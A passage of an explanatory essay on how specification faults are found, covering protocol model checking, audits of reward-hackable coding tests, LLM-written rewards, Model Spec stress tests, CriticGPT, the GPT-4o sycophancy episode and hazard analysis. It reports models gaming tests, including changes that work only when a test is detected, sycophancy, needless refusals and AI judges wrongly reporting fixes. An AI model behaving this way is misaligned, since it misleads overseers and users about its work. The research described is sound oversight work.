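1. A language model sorts a plain-language description into the protocol's rules, the actions that people and devices can take, the starting situation, and the security goals together with what attackers can do. A person checks the result.
2. Language-model agents translate each part into a logic language that the team designed for this purpose.
3. Other agents and programs look for errors in the translation and have them corrected.
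4. A model checker explores the sequences of events that the translated protocol allows and reports any that break a security goal.

Each party in the protocol is either trusted or untrusted. A trusted party follows the rules, while an untrusted one can act out of turn, or not at all, using any information it has. In the billing example, an analyst could mark the other programs on the internal network as untrusted, and the model checker would find that R no longer holds.

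Fang and colleagues report 35 flaws, 30 of them previously unknown. They confirmed all 30 on real devices, and 14 manufacturers have acknowledged the problems. LL-Verifier analyses the design, not the code, so these are mostly specification flaws.

Some involve assumptions much like the one behind the Warsaw accident. When someone sets up a Philips Hue lighting hub, the company's server has to work out which user is standing next to it. The server accepted any user who shared the hub's public internet address. At home, that user is usually a member of the household, but on a university campus many strangers may share one address. Several other manufacturers assumed that removing a guest's access in the app would remove it everywhere. The server stopped accepting the guest's commands, but the device still accepted them.

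This is the strongest evidence in the field that automated tools can expose wrong design assumptions, but people supplied much of the information they needed. The model checker can find the Hue flaw only if its model allows a stranger to share the hub's address. If the description had included the assumption that everyone at an address belongs to the same household, the checker would have missed the flaw.

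The translation also sometimes needed human correction. In a test on 29 protocols, 19 of the models could reveal the flaw without it, and the rest needed an average of 2.3 manual corrections. The failures included the Hue protocol and all five protocols that the team had taken from earlier research.

LL-Verifier doesn't automatically choose which parties to treat as untrusted, but trying every combination should be quick. A typical protocol in the test had four parties, which gives 16 combinations of trusted and untrusted, and checking one model took less than half a second. Even if untrusted parties made each check several times slower, a tool could try all 16 within a minute or so. Interpreting the results would be harder. Many combinations would break a goal simply because few designs can protect customers if an attacker controls the manufacturer's own server, so someone would have to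 decide which failures were worth preventing.

The security goals involve similar decisions. LL-Verifier currently supports two: an attacker must not be able to remotely interfere with ownership of a device, or to control a device without permission. Fang and colleagues chose not to focus on attackers who take over a device while next to it, because some older products assume that anyone with physical access may do so. They did count it as a flaw if a visitor could still interfere after leaving. These choices are reasonable for a family home, but the owner of a holiday flat, who leaves strangers alone with the devices every week, might well want protection from guests who take over a device during their stay.

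## Can automated oversight find faults in the rewards, tests and written rules that shape AI systems?

Developers who train AI systems write specifications too. During training, a grader scores each of the model's attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, a reward formula or another model that applies written principles. In each case it serves as the specification, the trained model is the implementation, and the developers' aims are the requirement. For a coding agent, the parts of Zave and Jackson's formula might be:

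- R: the agent's change repairs the fault that a user reported.
- S: the agent's change passes the task's tests.
- W: any change that passes these tests repairs the fault.

A model that fails the tests has an implementation flaw. If it passes them with a change that doesn't fix the fault, it scores well but misses the aim, which AI researchers call specification gaming. The sorting program that returns an empty list is a small example. Training tends to find the cases where W is false, because it samples a great many behaviours and reinforces whichever ones score well. Ordinary use is less likely to find them, since worn lift machinery, for example, does not search for the distance at which the controller fails.

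A monitor that applies the same grader can't detect gaming, because the grader scores gaming highly by definition. Running the same tests again on the finished model's work gives the same score. The monitor needs other evidence that the software fault is gone, such as different tests, a repair known to be correct or a report from someone who uses the software.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

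Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used known fixes to look for gaps in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. Each task comes with a gold patch, the project developers' own fix.

A language model acted as the attacker on 49 of the tasks. It received the description of the fault, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and proposed up to three changes meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the changes the attacker was confident in. For each task, another model then wrote a short program to try the passing changes on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan called a task hackable if at least one passing change behaved differently from the gold patch. The figures are percentages of the 49 tasks, and those for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs.

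| Attacker | Hackable | Hackable, counting only inputs that the task describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 32.0 | 10.2 |

Some of the wrong changes worked only for the values in the tests, and others behaved correctly only when they detected that a test was running. The last column is the safer measure, because a change that differs from the gold patch on an unspecified input may be a valid alternative. The tests also looked more than twice as bad when a newer model attacked them, so an audit with a weak attacker can make a grader look safer than it is.

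The audit needed to compare each change with the gold patch. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not see the gold patch, 28 of the 91 passing changes it offered as exploits were essentially the same as that patch. An earlier version of the audit, which lacked this check, counted three tasks as hackable even though the attacker had passed them only by fixing the fault.

An attack shows what the tests allow but not what models learn from them, so Rajan also examined recorded attempts that developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The developers had kept each attempt because it passed the tests. Of the 873 attempts that Rajan could compare with the gold patch, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from it on an input that the task described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 others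 to be wrong. The share judged wrong is therefore 6.4% counting only attempts that both models marked, and 10.5% counting those that either marked. No person labelled any of the attempts. Similar checks on two other training sets gave 5.4% and 2.3%.

The gold patch also serves as a specification, and it can be wrong. In 15 of the differences that Claude Opus 5.5 judged harmless, the trained agent followed the task description more closely than the gold patch did.

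Graders can also be too tolerant in ways that attackers miss. Rajan tested this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific work. He corrupted the reference results in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them for grading. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, though none of the earlier one-shot attacks had beaten them. Rajan repaired four. The fifth accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and repairing it requires an expert to decide how much error is tolerable in that kind of map.

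It is unclear how much harm these gaps do in training. Rajan cites research in which models that learned to game tests in real coding environments later misbehaved more broadly. But Rajan also cites an experiment on small programming problems in which leaky tests changed later performance by only 0.20 points.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The opposite fault is a test that rejects programs although they do what the task description asks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which the company chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

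- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the description left open. One task asked for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so they rejected any solution without a function of that name.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
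- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

About 82 tasks were therefore faulty, or 16% of the whole set. The true share may be higher, since the engineers didn't review 362 of the tasks.

People identified the faults, but they knew where to look because a model had repeatedly failed the tasks. This help was valuable because three experts had already screened every task in 2024 to remove such problems. But repeated failure only points to tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient produce successes, which give nobody a reason to investigate. Even a test that is too strict can go unnoticed if a model has learned the detail missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from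 the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* offers a rare direct comparison between automated and human review. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each of those tasks. The agent review classified 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classified 249 as broken.

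The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers called this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The true share is probably higher than both, because the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and the filter relied partly on models' failures. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Another team later spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks, but when Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 of them still accepted a wrong program.

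### Rewards written by a model

Developers can also ask a language model to write the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly in small grid worlds. In one, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The basic reward comes only at the goal, which an untrained agent hardly ever reaches by chance, so the language model writes a function that adds rewards along the way.

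These functions failed mainly by misreading the grid world's data or by giving the agent too much intermediate reward. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the function gives 0.2 for each step the agent holds the key. An agent that picks up the key and wanders for 100 steps collects 20, so it has no reason to open the door.

There is a known way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Give every state s a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and pay the following when the agent moves from s to s′:

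F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. If Φ is zero at the end of the attempt, the added rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount. The AI-written functions did not have to take this form, so they had no such guarantee. In a simple task with lava to avoid, agents with an AI-written reward succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 64% for agents with only the basic reward, although results varied widely between runs.

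To find bad rewards, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 attempts and compared its average reward with how often it reached the goal. An average above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested flooding. The language model then received its old code, these figures and a warning, and rewrote the code, up to three times. On a large key-and-door task, agents reached the goal in 97.6% of attempts with the revised rewards and 2.3% with the basic reward alone. On another task, success rose from 31.2% with the model's first version to 86.7% after revision.

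The automatic diagnosis accounts for only part of the gain, because much of it also appeared when the model was given a fixed list of common mistakes without any diagnosis of its own code. When Wang and colleagues gave this list to both sides of the comparison, none of six tests with three models showed a statistically reliable advantage for the revisions.

The diagnosis works because the grid world records whether the agent reached the goal, and the AI-written reward does not affect that record. In simulations of running, which have no single point of success, the same rule raised false alarms and made the feedback worse. Watching the trend in total reward removed one cause of the false alarms but did not reliably improve the running.

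### Contradictions and gaps in written rules

A conversation has no goal square either, so developers of chatbots write down how they want their models to behave and use the document in training and evaluation. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for its faults by looking for requests on which models disagree:

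1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Language models turned each pair into a user's request that makes it hard to respect both values, with two further versions in which the user leans towards one of them. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats.
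3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered.
4. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

The disagreement among a group of models M on a request x is

D(x, M) = the larger of SD(scores for value 1) and SD(scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models in M. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models.

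Three models from different companies then read the Model Spec and judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. They found all five answers non-compliant on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The share rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. If five very different answers all violate the rules, there may be no answer that complies.

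Zhang and colleagues read the flagged cases and found contradictions between principles. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous content. When a request could serve either research or harm and no rule mentions that kind of information, answering seems to violate the restrictions and refusing seems to violate the assumption of good intentions. They also found gaps. When asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed all the answers because the Model Spec gave them no grounds for preferring the more helpful ones.

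Disagreement between models does not show whether the fault lies in the written rules or in a model. For example, several larger models refused a harmless request for code that uses the Rust language's "unsafe" feature, while smaller ones complied. The refusals are an implementation flaw, because correcting them would not require changing the rules.

Faults on which the models agree are even harder to find this way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the principle that models should present any point on a range of opinion, though someone defending the refusal could cite the Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. Either way, comparing the models' responses did not reveal a problem, because they all refused. Models trained on similar text may also share a misreading, as happened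 in the votes among translations, and if a rule is clear but bad, obedient models will all follow it.

The judges were not very consistent either. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.42), and Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48.1% of answers, while the other two faulted about 36%. At the highest level of disagreement, the 9.7% rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count. Zhang and colleagues treat disagreements between judges as further clues to unclear wording. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a home-school science course that leaves out evolution is factually inaccurate or merely incomplete. Such disagreements are a good way to choose passages for people to review. But the evidence that the document is at fault comes from reading selected examples, so it is uncertain how many flagged requests expose a real contradiction.

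*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's automatic tests, which cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible and can reveal where a model departs from the text. If training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the document. People have to make that choice, and OpenAI lists public feedback and ambiguities noticed during development among the usual reasons for revising the text.

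In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Relying on judgement is a sensible response to missing requirements, because nobody can write a rule for every case, such as the F-22's flight across the date line.

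The change also makes oversight harder in one respect, because a checker can compare an answer with a rule more easily than with a value, and when a model fills a gap with its own judgement, there is no text to check that judgement against. The new Model Spec, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants takes the decision away from them. It tells the model instead to point out what the person may have overlooked and let them choose. It also tells the model to report its disagreements with decisions, which could bring some bad rules to light. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Such examples would also do little to help a judge model rule on those cases. *Emerging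 International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing these documents.

### AI critics

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the ratings become the reward. If the raters overlook an error, training rewards it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to help raters catch such errors. It is a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on errors in other models' answers.

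To make most of its training material, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug as though they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic sometimes missed it. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Their rankings were more reliable because they knew where the bug was. A rater who doesn't know of any bug can't easily tell whether a critique has missed one.

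CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real bugs.

Inserted bugs are implementation flaws, because the contractor changes the answer and leaves the question as it was. A critic trained on them learns to find departures from a request, not faults in the request itself. However, CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", and most of those tasks did not involve code. The ratings act as the specification in training, so CriticGPT had found places where the specification was wrong. It could do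 so because it could still compare the answer with the original question.

Later evidence suggests that critics' judgments should not be final where a program can be run. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the exploits in the SWE-bench audit. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the gold patch, so they would have penalized correct work. An AI judge then decided whether each test would block its exploit. Of the 61 approvals that Rajan could check by running the test, 31 were right. In one configuration, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

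Results improved greatly once every new test had to pass on the gold patch and fail on the wrong program. This procedure produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong repairs that Rajan eventually identified in the training data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. These tests block mistakes that someone has already found, and they depend on the accuracy of the gold patch and of the reviews that labelled the repairs as wrong.

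### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

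The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In the formula's terms, the new reward depended on the assumption that people approve of answers that are good for them.

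OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results before release, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and habits with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it. This trial had much the same weakness as a monitor that applies the training grader, because thumbs-up ratings contributed to both the reward and the measure of success.

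Some expert testers who talked with the model before release thought it felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures rather than these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The company's written rules, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update had an implementation flaw when judged against them. If the combined rewards are treated as the specification, the flaw was in the specification, because the rewards encouraged sycophancy and the model learned it. The failure arose when the developers turned the written principles into numerical rewards. Checking the updated model's conversations against the Model Spec might have caught it if the check had included conversations that tempt a model to flatter.

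Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said that behaviour problems could now block a release. The new tests should catch a second sycophantic model, but they can't cover faults that nobody has thought to measure. To catch those, the company promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, even when the figures look good. It didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that proved harmless, so the false alarm rate of their impressions is unknown.

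## What outside evidence exposes a wrong assumption?

Some testers thought the sycophantic update to GPT-4o felt slightly off. They were judging it by their own expectations, which OpenAI's rewards and release tests did not include. Developers can get evidence from outside a specification by asking people, analysing how the system could cause harm, or watching the system run.

### Asking people

A coding agent with an incomplete task can guess or ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this choice on 300 software and database tasks. In each task, annotators had removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only when asked about it specifically.

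On the software tasks, four models found 24% to 36% of the gaps, and 26% to 57% of their questions were relevant. They solved 67% to 85% of the tasks within three attempts when given full information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. The drop is large partly because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of finding each gap would find all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time.

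*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A language model that knew the complete requirements played the client, and the agent could ask it any number of questions before writing code. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) describes a similar test on bug reports with details removed, in which one model wrote the questions and another did the programming. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

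| Study and model asking the questions | No questions | With questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| Li and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues: GPT-5 | 22.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues: small model trained to ask | 22.4 | 36.8 | 41.6 |

Asking the client questions helps, but the agents stopped too early. Li and colleagues tested nine models and found that, when the agent ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed on average only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

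The timing of questions also matters. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 26% of the time when it could keep asking questions while it wrote code and 49% when it couldn't, possibly because it confused its earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. But an agent also can't ask everything before it has looked around. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The two results are compatible, because the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the project's files before they finished asking. The best order therefore seems to be to explore, then ask, then write the code.

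The agents' work cost between $0.10 and $11 per task in SWE-Clar, which is trivial for a $4,000 job. The client's time is worth more, so needless questions matter. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured them on 80 fully specified programming problems. Claude Code asked at least one question on 5% of them and OpenHands, another coding agent, on 32.5%, although both ran the same small model. On incomplete problems, the two agents asked only 6% and 8% of the necessary questions. The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Claude Haiku asked for confirmation in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

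Prompting can get some agents to ask about incomplete tasks more often. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of incomplete tasks when told only that it could. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on 18%, and it asked needlessly on 3% of complete tasks. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, a separate phase for questions raised the success rate but also the share of unnecessary questions.

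### Questions that nobody can answer, or thinks to ask

CONTRA, a method from Fang and colleagues, tries to select only questions whose answers would change the program. For each candidate question, a model generates two plausible answers and writes three programs for each. CONTRA runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs and keeps the question if the two groups give different results on some input. A group's result counts only when at least two of its three programs agree. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised the share of necessary questions that were asked from 15% to 37%, but the share of asked questions that were useful fell from 59% to 50%. The share of correct final programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%, perhaps because GPT-5.5 had often guessed the intended behaviour without asking.

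CONTRA also discards any question that the requirement already answers. This saves the user time, but it rules out the most useful question about a false assumption. If the lift's documents state that the car rises 8 inches after the motor stops, "Does it really rise 8 inches?" counts as already answered. Other studies classify questions similarly. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, 53% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had already stated, compared with 24% about one the user had left out. Most of that 53% were probably a waste of time, but the figure would also include any question from an agent that had good reason to doubt a stated fact.

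These experiments therefore measure how well agents recover missing or unclear requirements. They provide little evidence about wrong ones, apart from the contradictions that make up 22% of the gaps in HiL-Bench.

People can also answer only what they know. A user can usually share an error message but is unlikely to know the order in which a program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the original bug report contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this definition. The researchers trained their small model to prefer answerable questions about the details that matter most, and it matched GPT-5 with three questions per task instead of five. When they trained it without the reward for answerability, its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking no questions.

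Simulated users are probably more helpful than real ones. The simulated client in SWE-Clar had the final requirements from the start. In the real conversations behind the tasks, though, about 31% of the requirements that followed the initial request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Some of those clients may not have known at the start what they would want. Wrong answers also do harm. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with such an answer averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others.

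The person who answers may share the specification writer's false belief. In 1992, for example, an engineer would probably have said yes if asked whether the A320's switches reliably showed that the aircraft was on the runway.

### Working back from harm

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at MIT, starts with the harm and works back to the beliefs that could cause it. Many older hazard analysis methods concentrate on parts that break. STPA also covers dangerous interactions between parts that are each working "as designed", as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) puts it. Even in heavy industry, equipment failures may explain little of an accident. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) notes that random device failures accounted for few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion.

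Van Lamsweerde's car, which releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, can illustrate the four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The loss to prevent is that the car injures someone. One hazard that could lead to it is that the car moves when nobody intends to drive.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws what controls what, and what information comes back. Here a controller operates the handbrake, and the information is the speed of the engine.
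3. **Unsafe control actions.** These are commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances. For every command, the analyst considers what happens if it is missing, if it comes when it shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Releasing the handbrake while the driver is only sitting in the parked car is unsafe.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for reasons why the controller might issue that command. One is a mistake in its process model, the picture of the surroundings on which it acts. This controller treats a faster engine as proof that the driver has pressed the accelerator, so the analyst lists everything else that can speed up an engine.

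The last step identifies the air conditioning as a possible cause only if one of the analysts knows that air conditioning speeds up the engine. STPA narrows the search from everything that could go wrong with a car to the possible causes of one misleading signal, but the analysts have to supply the facts about how the car works. An analyst who had left injuries to bystanders off the list of losses might never have reached this step.

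A person can be the controller too. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) analyses a hospital system that warns physicians when an infant's condition worsens. If the alarm comes late, the physician has outdated information about the infant, and treatment that is reasonable given that information may be dangerous. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to engineers who supervise an AI model. Shutting the model down is unsafe if the engineer does it only after the model has refused several commands, or while the model is working normally.

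The main drawback is the skilled labour required, because the number of cases grows quickly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports several unsafe control actions for each command, which it describes as typical, and the analysts recorded the hazards linked to each action.

### Language models as hazard analysts

An ordinary program can do part of this work, such as listing the 80 cases to consider in the third step for a system with 20 commands, but judging those cases is harder. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a talk at an MIT workshop, ChatGPT failed to state a single hazard in the form that the STPA handbook requires. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy for models tested on parts of analyses that engineers and researchers had already completed.

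*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) describes a system that extracts the components for an STPA from a document. Repeating the query raised the share of correct items it found to about 92%, where it levelled off, while the share of extracted items that were correct steadily fell. This is a good result for finding what a document contains, but a false assumption often involves something the document leaves out, such as air conditioning in an analysis of handbrakes.

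Comparisons with expert work are less favourable. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of hazard analysis from the car industry, found that models often identified the main malfunction but left out the circumstances that made it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or surrounding traffic. They also misjudged how easily a driver could avoid the accident. Many false assumptions fail in such circumstances. For example, the A320's reverser lock caused trouble in a crosswind landing on a wet runway. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) reviews the field and also lists missed rare hazards and unstated assumptions among the recurring problems.

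Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a tool that guides a language model through hazard analysis in stages and gives it relevant documents. In a small trial on a factory where people and machines work together, the tool produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop. But its list was less complete than one made by experts alone.

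That comparison does not show how well experts do when they start from a model's list. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) warns that a draft can focus an engineer's attention on the hazards it contains. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants were not safety engineers, and models have improved since, so the effect on engineers using current models may be larger or smaller. Still, writing their own list before reading the model's would be an easy precaution for engineers.

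### Surprises aboard spacecraft

Some requirements are discovered only when the system runs. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) studied this at JPL in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*. They read 463 reports that testers wrote during integration and system testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, and 189 critical reports from the operators of seven spacecraft already in flight.

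The table combines their counts with those from an earlier paper by Lutz and Mikulski, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, which covers the same flight reports.

| What the report revealed | How the project responded | Testing | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new requirement | Changed the software | 46 | 11 |
| A new requirement | Changed the operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
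| Correct software that surprised people | Changed the documents | 5 | 3 |
| Correct software that surprised people | Changed nothing | 26 | 4 |
| All | | 80 (17%) | 25 (13%) |

The two percentages aren't comparable, because the flight reports include only critical problems.

In the cases where the software was correct, it did what its specification required, but a person had expected something else. One tester thought a data channel showed the current value of a counter, but it showed the highest value so far, which the fault-protection software needed. Another sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but they took effect when the unit restarted. On one spacecraft, the command to "deploy" an instrument cover closed it.

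A checker that compared these programs with their specifications would have found no mismatch. Testers and operators caught the problems because they reported any behaviour that differed from what they expected, so their expectations served as the oracle. Projects tend to dismiss such reports as false alarms, which Lutz and Mikulski think is a mistake. If the late commands surprised a tester, they could also surprise an operator in flight. The table's 26 testing reports are those where Lutz and Mikulski thought the same confusion could recur after launch.

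The 11 changes to flight software show how hard some requirements are to foresee. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski found that seven dealt with rare events and four compensated for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits. In one rare event, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, so it could not work out its position. All 11 changes added something new rather than correcting an existing requirement that was wrong.

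Lutz and Mikulski recommend thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning, but doubt that any simple change to the development process would have prevented these cases. Prokop similarly thought that a minority of the incidents in her collection could not have been foreseen with reasonable effort.

Evidence from operation can come only after a spacecraft is lost. Two of the seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, were lost at Mars. When a spacecraft survives, engineers can often send it new software. For example, when Deep Space 1's orientation sensor failed, they reprogrammed its camera to do the job.

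### Monitoring an assumption

A computer can check for some of these failures while the system runs. Engineers choose an assumption that the specification depends on and find a second way to measure the same fact, and the computer compares the two. Fickas and Feather described this idea in 1995, and Lutz and Mikulski mention it as a possible way to anticipate problems in flight.

For the A320 at Warsaw, let G be true when both shock-absorber switches signal compression, which the control system treats as being on the ground. Let M be true when an independent instrument shows that the wheels are at runway height. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, might serve. The monitor would then apply this rule:

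raise an alarm if G ≠ M for longer than t seconds

At Warsaw, the left shock absorber compressed nine seconds after the right main gear touched down, and the aircraft covered about 84 metres per second in that time. With t set to 2 and a perfect altimeter, the alarm would have come seven seconds before the shock absorber compressed, when the aircraft had almost 600 metres more runway ahead of it.

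Real altimeters are not perfect, and an aircraft often floats just above the runway before it touches down. A monitor that mistook this for a landing would raise a false alarm. A larger t would prevent many of these alarms, but every extra second uses up another 84 metres of runway. The second measurement must also not fail at the same time as the first, whether for the same reason or a different one. Wheel speed would have been a poor choice at Warsaw, because the aircraft was probably aquaplaning.

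An alarm alone would not have stopped the aircraft either, because the crew could not override the locks. Letting the monitor unlock the reversers would carry the same risk as any other override. The monitor might have been more useful on earlier flights. If it had recorded every landing on which G and M disagreed for a second or two, engineers could have learned from ordinary crosswind landings that the assumption was weak.

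*DURA-CPS* (2025) gives a rough idea of alarm rates for a different kind of monitor, which checked the manoeuvres a language model proposed in simulated driving. It raised an alarm in one of 15 normal runs, in 13 of 15 runs where an attacker had inserted a false obstacle, and in nine of 15 where the attacker had falsified another vehicle's path. The car still crashed in three of the runs with a falsified path. These figures can't be applied to the rule above, because the monitor judged whether each manoeuvre was safe and did not compare two measurements of the same fact. Fifteen normal runs are also too few for a precise false alarm rate.

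Somebody also has to write the assumption down before a computer can monitor it. The shock-absorber rule is an obvious one to write down because the whole design depends on it. But if no engineer has thought of debris, nobody will write "no debris will pass in front of the sensors", and no monitor will check it. The operators of the blinded spacecraft could tell that something was wrong without such a written assumption.

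### Comparing the three

| | Asking people | Hazard analysis | The running system |
|---|---|---|---|
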